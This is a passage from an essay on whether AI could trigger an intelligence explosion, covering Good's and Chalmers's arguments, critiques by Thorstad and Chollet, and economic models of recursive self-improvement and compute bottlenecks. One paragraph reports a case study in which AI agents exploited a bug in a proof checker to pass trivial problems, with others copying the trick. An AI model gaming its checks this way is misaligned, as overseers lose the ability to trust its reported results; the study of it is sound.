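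These are good reasons to distrust any graph with "intelligence" on one axis. But we can sometimes compare minds without a scale. An athlete who wins all ten events in a decathlon is the best, however many points each event is worth. Likewise, a machine that outperformed the best people at practically every cognitive task would be superintelligent under any sensible weighting. Without a scale, it also makes no sense to say that humans are near the top.

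The objection matters more while machines are better than us at some tasks and worse at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at tasks that look obvious. In their view, neither such failures nor a high score on one kind of test is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

### Can a system trained on human work surpass it?

Predicting text can be harder than writing it, so learning from human text doesn't necessarily limit a language model to the abilities of the people who wrote it. As Yudkowsky has pointed out, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model would have to factor it, which is much harder than multiplying.

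Models can also improve on individual writers by combining what many people know. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. A model that learns how people answer and gives the most common answer gets the same benefit. It can also connect facts from different fields when no single person has studied all of them. But combining opinions doesn't correct mistakes that most people make. If each person had only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority would nearly always be wrong.

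A system needs another source of information to go beyond what any of the writers knew. AlphaGo Zero got it by playing Go against itself, starting with only the rules and random moves. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search looked several moves ahead, which usually produced a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training adjusted the network to predict both the move chosen by the search and the eventual winner of the game. The improved network made later searches better. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

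DeepMind also trained a similar network on games by human experts. That network predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. So in Go, imitating people did limit how well a program could play, and self-play removed that limit.

Reinforcement learning does something similar for language models when a program can check their answers. Nobody has to show the models a solution, so they can learn methods that no person has thought of. The checking is essential. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving and can get worse.

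The method can only be as reliable as its checker. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Some agents copied the trick, while others reported the cheating and called for a boycott. Many fields have no automatic checker, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that performance may level off in those fields.

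Genewein and colleagues also discuss a deeper worry they call the abstraction barrier. Current models learned ideas such as force and causality from people who had already worked them out, and they may be unable to form new ideas of that kind from raw observations. A model trained on just as much text, all of it from before Newton, would be unlikely to arrive at general relativity. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar test in which a machine would have to discover general relativity from what Einstein knew, and he said in 2025 that no system could do it.

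The pre-Newtonian version of the test compares one model with a whole civilisation. No person in 1650 could have discovered relativity either, however clever, because the discovery depended on another 250 years of work on mathematics, instruments and measurements. Hassabis's version is fairer, since one person, Einstein, passed it. Genewein and colleagues add that even if the barrier is real, large groups of machines might still far exceed human ability.

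### Results beyond the best humans

Since 2025, AI systems have produced several results that the best people had not achieved. At the 2025 final of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Judges check solutions by running them on test data that contestants can't see. Of these results, this one is the weakest evidence about any upper limit to human intelligence, because the contestants were students with five hours to work, and the organisers already had solutions.

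In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and thought that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians verified the model's proof.

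By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had disproved another old conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns sets of polynomial formulas that turn one point into another. According to it, if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, other polynomials can always reverse the formulas. To check the counterexample, a mathematician only has to calculate the determinant and confirm that two different points end up in the same place. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

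The most impressive result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 after working with the company's model Claude for about six weeks. An OpenAI model had proved a weaker version in October. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he had never expected to see even the weaker version proved in his lifetime.

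Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from the previous ones. A day later, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified that it was correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they checked it with several independent programs, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checks on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

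The agents at the simulated conference discovered that a checker can confirm only the statement it receives. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two more tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched the standard statement of the hypothesis. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the checkers also confirmed that the proof didn't depend on unproven assumptions, and Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

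This is strong evidence that the best humans are not at the upper limit of mathematical ability, since many of them had tried to prove the hypothesis. It is weaker evidence of what machines can do alone, because Alpöge steered the work towards promising approaches, although he says that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Alessandro Maria Masullo has also written a 900-page draft of a rival proof without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still checking it. If it holds up, a person could prove the hypothesis too, but the AI-assisted proof will still have been verified first.

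The proof may eventually provide evidence about the abstraction barrier. In March 2026, Tao said that a proof would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. If the proof contains a new type of mathematics, and that part came from Claude, it would show that models can form original concepts. But James Maynard, another Oxford mathematician, says that no human fully understands the proof yet, so it is too early to tell.

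### Where people are still ahead

All four results come from mathematics and programming, where answers are unusually easy to check. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the same models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Nobody can run a wedding thousands of times to find the best plan, and the guests may disagree about whether it went well.

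Genewein and colleagues write that today's models are clearly weak at learning continually from experience, handling very long tasks and planning reliably. Giving a model more time to think improves its performance, but the gains eventually level off. People also learn from far fewer examples than models do.

Developers are working on all of these problems, and none is known to be permanent, but they matter in most jobs. A new employee who makes a mistake on Monday will usually remember it on Friday, whereas a model with fixed parameters has to look it up in its notes.

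## Does a more intelligent system become better at building its successor?

Even if machines can become more intelligent than people, they may not be good at building their own successors. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument that they would be. He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

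Good (1962) made an earlier version of the argument, starting from brains. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, since our ancestors had been human for only a tiny part of evolutionary history. A machine with the intelligence of a human baby would probably cost many times as much as the lizard machine, but one with the intelligence of a baby Newton would cost only a few per cent more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In this version, machines reach the human level by being made larger, then surpass it by designing better machines.

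### How large is each improvement?

Suppose people build the best machine they can, and it is better than they are at designing AI. It can then design a machine better than itself, because it is the best that people could design. If the second machine is also a better designer than the first, it can design a third that is better still, and so on. Good's argument is a reason to expect each machine to be better than the last, but we can't tell from it how much better.

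The table shows two possibilities. The first machine's ability to design AI counts as 100, in imaginary units.

| Improvements so far | Every gain is 10% | Each percentage gain is half the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 4 | 146.4 | 119.9 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

Ability grows without bound if every gain is 10 per cent, but never reaches 122 if the gains keep halving, from 10 per cent to 5, 2.5 and so on. Good's premises fit both columns, because every machine in each column surpasses people and designs something better than itself.

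Ability can increase a lot before it levels off. If the first gain were 100 per cent and each later one were half the one before, ability would level off at almost five times its starting value. Shrinking percentage gains don't always lead to a ceiling. If every machine added a fixed 10 points, the percentage gain would keep falling, but ability would eventually pass any level.

The table also doesn't show how long each generation takes. At 10 per cent a generation, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations. That is about half a century if each generation takes a year, but less than a year if each takes a week. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest, where the balance grows exponentially but too slowly to be called a wealth explosion.

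Faster machines could design their successors in less time. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) imagines a machine that takes two years to design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. That successor needs only one year to design the next machine, which needs six months, and so on, so infinitely many generations would fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop this process at some point. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

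Good's argument has another gap, because he compared his machine with a single person. Thousands of people build modern AI, using tools and knowledge produced by many more. A machine could be better at building AI than any one engineer and still be worse than the whole field. Running many copies might make up the difference, if they worked well together.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers restated the argument in steps so that critics could see which one they had to deny.

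1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades. All three premises assume that nothing prevents people or machines from using their abilities to build AI. A nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest could prevent this.

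Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, and engineers should eventually be able to simulate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to do it much faster. He admits that every route to AI had proved surprisingly difficult.

The second premise depends on people building the first human-level AI with what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get a more intelligent result. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds but isn't extendible, because improving how people conceive doesn't make their children more intelligent. Simulating a brain may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a person is only as intelligent as that person. Machine learning seems extendible, because developers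 can improve the learning method or train for longer. They have done both many times since 2010, so this premise has more support now than it had then.

Chalmers supports the third premise with Good's argument but adds a minimum size for each improvement. Suppose the first machine beyond the human level is more intelligent than its designer by a certain ratio. If every machine can build a successor that is more intelligent by at least the same ratio, enough repetitions will lead to superintelligence. This rules out the series that levels off, but only by assuming that the gains don't shrink.

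Chalmers calls that assumption the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one for an opponent to attack, because it could fail in three ways. Intelligence might have an upper limit, returns might diminish as in the table, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. But overall, he thought an explosion was more likely to fail because people or machines chose not to build the next system. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he answered 26 commentaries on his paper and said he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis.

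The argument works if the thesis is true of just one type of AI for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. It also works for any other ability, if having more of that ability makes a system proportionately better at building systems that have it. Chalmers suggests programming as an example. A programming explosion would matter most if better programmers were also better at other things, or could at least build systems that were. Otherwise machines might keep getting better at writing software without getting better at other tasks, such as negotiating a peace treaty.

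Chalmers defends the thesis by arguing that small differences in ability can have large effects. The difference between Turing and an average person is small on the scale of possible minds, yet Turing helped invent the computer.

### Does research get harder faster than researchers get better?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives two reasons why the Turing example doesn't support the proportionality thesis. First, the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that large gains would continue. Second, using it as evidence assumes that intelligence and design ability are the same thing, but some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and couldn't have designed a computer.

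Thorstad's broader objection is that an intelligence explosion requires very fast growth to continue for a very long time. Fast growth often stops. In 1960, for example, a well-known model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion, and its growth is slowing. Thorstad thinks the claim that AI could sustain very fast growth is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect growth to slow.

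One reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research as at the start. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch go first. A better angler would still find the remaining fish harder to catch, so replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't remove the problem.

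The usual reply is that research capacity can grow faster than the difficulty. Chips kept improving at a steady exponential rate because the industry kept adding researchers and money. There were 21 or 22 doublings in those 43 years, so an 18-fold rise in difficulty means each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. With a fixed number of researchers, the doublings would have come faster and faster if each one had made the researchers 20 per cent more productive, but would have slowed down if the gain had been only 10 per cent. Thorstad objects that even a small rise in difficulty per round becomes very large over many rounds, but the same is true of a small rise in capacity. He also notes that some models used to defend an intelligence explosion already assume that ideas get harder to find.

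Bottlenecks could also slow growth. If a computer program spends nine-tenths of its time on steps that engineers can speed up and one-tenth on steps that they can't, it can never run more than ten times as fast. AI research may be similar, since somebody has to build chip factories and power stations, and experiments take time to run. A tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of research into one. But further progress on the fast steps would then help very little until somebody sped up the slow ones.

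Thorstad's third reason is physical. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together produces more heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits apply mainly to hardware, but better software could get more out of the same chips. Thorstad replies that researchers have worked on some important algorithms for a long time, so there may be little left to gain. Nobody knows how close today's learning methods are to the best possible ones.

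Finally, he argues that ability grows much more slowly than hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but it would be strange to call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

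This evidence partly depends on how we measure performance, since steady gains in Elo points are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Chalmers pointed out that his argument could succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it. For recursive self-improvement, the useful scale would be the amount of AI research a system can do, which chess ratings don't measure.

Together, these objections make a strong case against assuming that growth would continue through many orders of magnitude, but a weaker one against a shorter burst of growth. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reviews recent criticism by philosophers and reaches a similar conclusion. It considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could change AI models' capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety. The series that levels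 off at almost five times its starting value shows how both could be true.

### Chollet's argument from science

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay and again on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *François Chollet*. He says people who expect an explosion treat intelligence as a property of a brain alone, like the height of a building. In his view, it comes from a brain, a body and an environment working together, so improving only the brain soon stops helping. He argues that Einstein became a great physicist because a genius met a great problem at the right time. Otherwise, Einstein might have remained a patent clerk.

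Chollet also thinks that much of human intelligence is outside our heads, in books, computers, institutions and other people. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguish intelligence, an individual's mental capacity, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. Chollet thinks that only a civilisation could build a human-level AI, and that an AI would be no more able than a person to build its successor alone.

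Chollet adds that science is already a system that improves itself, since it leads to better computers and instruments, which make science faster. Yet he sees no explosion. The numbers of scientists and papers have grown exponentially, while progress has been roughly linear. He cites work by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. The total significance of the discoveries in each period stayed about the same. Chollet argues that progress makes further progress harder, because newcomers have more to learn, larger groups spend more time communicating, and the remaining experiments are more expensive.

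He doesn't present this as a proof, and he accepts that something like an explosion may be possible in a single field. In a more recent post, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, where at some point any further improvement is tiny. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and disputes this post. A perfect learner would be such an upper bound, but we don't know how close humans are to it.

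### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agrees that every mind needs some experience of its environment, but denies that it must have a lot. Chollet had asked how a newborn human brain would cope in the body of an octopus. Yudkowsky replies that if an AI took three days to learn to control such a body, the delay would hardly matter.

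Chollet had also argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, citing a theorem that no method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that most of those problems have no pattern, unlike the real world. Suppose you must predict the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance works well only for coins with roughly that bias. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151 ÷ 227, or about 67 per cent. Laplace's rule is more general than the fixed rule because it can learn any bias. A person is more general still, and would notice if the coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails. Intelligence can therefore be more or less general without working in every imaginable universe.

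Yudkowsky responds to the claim that only a civilisation can build AI by arguing that groups of people combine their abilities badly. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum with guidance from four chess masters. The game is a good example of how a group can waste talent, but chess is unusually hard to divide up because the players have to agree on each move. A thousand engineers can each work on a different part of an AI system.

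Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blames human institutions, the limits on how much knowledge a brain can hold, and the need for each generation to relearn it. But he rejects Chollet's general claim that self-improving systems don't grow exponentially, because the world economy has grown exponentially despite many bottlenecks. Both could be right about their own examples, since economic output can grow exponentially as more people use existing discoveries, even if the number of great discoveries each decade stays the same.

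The comparison with science also leaves out the most important part of Good's loop, which is that the improved system does the research itself. A better microscope helps scientists but doesn't create new ones, and each new scientist takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. If AI systems can do AI research, each copy of a better system adds a researcher immediately. The slow growth of science therefore supports the claim that discoveries get harder more strongly than the claim that a loop involving AI would fail to speed up.

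### What later events tell us

Some factual claims in this debate now look outdated. In 2017, Chollet described existing AI systems as extremely specialised, for example in playing Go or labelling photographs. Today a single language model can write software, translate and work on unsolved mathematics. He also wrote that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920. That claim is hard to maintain after the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the other results of 2026, although one remarkable year doesn't establish a new long-term rate.

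The same results weaken his argument about very intelligent people. He reasoned that if intelligence alone were so powerful, people with exceptional IQs would be solving major outstanding problems, which they mostly don't. Machines have now helped to solve some that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. But the machines relied on what they had learned from centuries of human mathematics, as well as on intelligence.

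That dependence supports Chollet's emphasis on culture. Developers trained language models on enormous amounts of human writing, and only then had them practise on problems, whereas Yudkowsky had expected that a general AI might teach itself to reason without human examples, much as AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go. But Yudkowsky had also asked why an AI couldn't "eat the Internet". Training on much of the Internet's text came close to that, so a machine evidently can absorb a great deal of culture without a human body or childhood.

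Yudkowsky also asked why a superhuman AI couldn't solve protein folding. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. It learned from more than 100,000 structures that scientists had worked out over several decades, so here too a machine went further by using data people had collected. Yudkowsky's bolder suggestions, that an AI might take over the stock market or build whatever biological systems it wanted, have not come true.

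None of these events shows how much faster AI research would go with better researchers. Chollet wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In its reply, MIRI imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times as fast but can't do new physics or biology experiments, and Yudkowsky guesses that progress might be 50 times as fast. That would mean only about 2 per cent of the work can't be sped up. If the share were 20 per cent, research could never go more than five times as fast, however quickly the researchers thought.

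## Under what conditions would self-improvement speed up instead of fading?

Self-improvement speeds up if research capacity grows faster than new improvements get harder to find. Economists compare these two effects with a standard equation. In studies that apply it to AI, the two effects are nearly equal, but the estimates are too uncertain to tell which is larger.

### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain how research improves technology:

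rate of progress = δ × L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here L is the amount of research labour and A is the level of technology. In studies of AI, A usually means software efficiency, which is how much work an AI system does with a given amount of compute. The constant δ sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because some of them repeat one another's work.

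The exponent β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L<sup>λ</sup> ÷ A<sup>β</sup>. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, this rate halves each time technology doubles. A field therefore needs more and more researchers to keep growing at a steady rate.

AI could supply them. Suppose AI can do all the research, and a company has an amount of compute C to run it on. The labour available is then C × A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Replacing L with C × A gives:

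rate of progress = δ × C<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

The percentage growth rate is now δ × C<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>λ−β</sup>. With a fixed stock of chips, growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller.

Researchers usually express this condition as the returns to research, r = λ ÷ β. This is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An r above 1 leads to a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone keeps AI progress accelerating while the stock of chips and human researchers stays fixed. (Some papers use r for the exponent 1 + λ − β instead, which passes 1 at the same point.)

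Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, work through a case where r is 0.7, nobody duplicates effort and the first doubling takes a month. For efficiency to double again, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/0.7</sup>, or about 2.7, so each doubling takes 2.7 times as much research as the one before. There are only twice as many automated researchers to do it, so it takes 35 per cent longer. If r is 1.4, each doubling takes 1.64 times as much research as the one before, so it takes 18 per cent less time.

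| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 30 days | 25 days |
| Third | 55 days | 30 days | 20 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 30 days | 17 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 30 days | 14 days |
| **All five (32-fold improvement)** | **300 days** | **152 days** | **106 days** |

Progress that is fading can still be fast for a while. With r at 0.7, efficiency improves 32-fold in 300 days, but the second 32-fold improvement takes more than three and a half years. With r at 1.4, the second takes only 40 days, and the equation predicts infinite efficiency after 169 days. Real progress would slow down before then, because r has to fall to zero as the software approaches the best that the chips can run.

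Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ. If duplicated effort reduces λ to 0.5 and r is still 1.4, each doubling takes 9 per cent less time than the one before, rather than 18 per cent less.

The one-month starting point is a guess. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months with human researchers. They expect full automation to cut the doubling time to a month or two, because the chips used to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it.

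### How large is r?

Past progress gives a rough estimate of r. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For image recognition, Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a certain type of logic problem.

Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole was between 1 and 4, partly because measurements of efficiency miss many of the new abilities that software brings. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the stock of chips had also grown over the period, and the extra compute for experiments may have led to some of the researchers' discoveries.

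In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) object that all such estimates rely on flawed data and models. For example, counting researchers misses any change in the average researcher's ability. Even a small error could reverse the conclusion, because in the long run self-improvement fades if r is 0.9 and speeds up if r is 1.1.

Even an explosion might be modest in size. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that one would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and only about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

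### More tasks and cheaper work

The standard model treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

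Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. He calls it capability when AI becomes able to do a larger share of research tasks, and efficiency when AI gets more done with each unit of compute on the tasks it already does.

In his model, research requires every kind of task, and extra work on one only partly makes up for too little on another. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited compute makes research only about six times as productive as it would be with human researchers alone, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit rises to about 370 times.

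Greater capability is not enough either. If a company employs 100 researchers and its chips can do the work of another 100, its total output can't exceed that of 200 researchers, however many tasks AI has learned to do. Spreading the same chips over more tasks doesn't add workers. An explosion therefore requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough, and in the long run the slower one determines the overall rate.

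Each kind has its own version of r, and both have to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency at 1.07, because efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year and the number of researchers about 2.4-fold.

For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needed people. After removing the part of the horizon's growth that came from extra chips, he gets returns of 3.45.

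Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. The 95 per cent interval was 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. If an estimate is almost exactly on the threshold and has a wide margin of error, about half the simulations will come out above the threshold, so the figure mainly reflects how little we know.

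The most useful thing to find out would be how quickly AI is becoming more efficient. Four estimates of this rate range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an intelligence explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

The capability estimate relies on the strong assumption that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. But a quick decision about which experiment to run may be harder for AI than a long programming job.

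The model also leaves out the compute that experiments and training require, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. But it could make an explosion look harder in two other ways. AI never takes over research completely in the model, and if AI surpassed the best people at choosing research directions, that would count only as a gain in efficiency.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the strength of the self-improvement loop while people still do part of the research. Better software makes models more capable, more capable models make research more productive, and more productive research improves the software. Progress accelerates by itself only if the product of these three effects exceeds 1.

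They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Doubling the efficiency of the software raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, as they assume, research productivity must also double over those 4.5 points to keep up the pace, a gain of about 15 per cent per point.

Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity after scores had risen by about 16 points, which is only 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, and conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, although the self-improvement loop seems to be getting stronger.

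This conclusion depends heavily on the value of r. Tadepalli reports that Ho and Whitfill estimated r at 1.89 for language models. With that value, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent per point, and a gain of 9 per cent would be just enough.

An acceleration could also be temporary, because of the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that end when the parts AI can improve reach their limits or no longer account for much of the cost.

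### Would experiments run short of compute?

Researchers have to test their ideas, often by training a model. If a company had a million automated researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might have to wait to run experiments.

Whether self-improvement speeds up or fades depends on how well careful thinking (labour) can replace experiments (compute). Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, adding labour can keep increasing research output even when compute stays the same, but if σ is below 1, output has a ceiling. For example, if σ is 0.5 and labour and compute start out equally important, unlimited labour would at most double research output.

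*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. When wages rose by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, the companies used about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

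Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, this time measuring compute by the number of experiments it could support at close to the size of the largest models. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour without extra experiments would bring no additional progress.

The two methods give opposite answers because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls tenfold but the largest models need a hundred times as many calculations, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Over the same period, the companies' spending on compute rose faster than their spending on staff. This looks like switching to the cheaper input if we use the price of a calculation, but like paying more for something they couldn't do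 without if we use the price of a large experiment.

The data are too weak to show which interpretation is right. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research compute at only one company in one year, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant in their data, and they accept that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

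The first estimate is fragile too. A different way of calculating compute prices lowered it to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

The underlying disagreement is about whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models. Eth and Davidson think researchers could learn a lot from small models. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could also design experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and concentrate on methods that need little compute.

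But if σ is below 1, learning from small models would have to keep getting easier. A researcher who can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many experiments, but that gain comes only once. More efficient software wouldn't solve the problem either, because companies would also use it to train better models, and the experiments would have to keep up with those models.

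Better algorithms may also need more compute before they become useful. Tadepalli cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6. If companies could no longer get more chips, much of this progress might stop.

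Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that developers found algorithms suited to large scales because they kept getting more compute. In that case, developers might find other kinds of improvement if their compute stopped growing.

In practice, computing power would probably continue to grow, because companies would earn more money from more capable AI and could spend it on chips. This would ease any shortage only as quickly as manufacturers could build the chips.

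### The time each improvement takes

In the standard model's equation, every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next one. Real self-improvement would happen in steps, since training a leading AI system can take months. The generation time is how long each step takes.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord illustrates its importance with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on those computers takes over improving them. As in Chalmers's example, each doubling then takes half as long as the one before (2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on), so infinitely many doublings would fit into 4 years.

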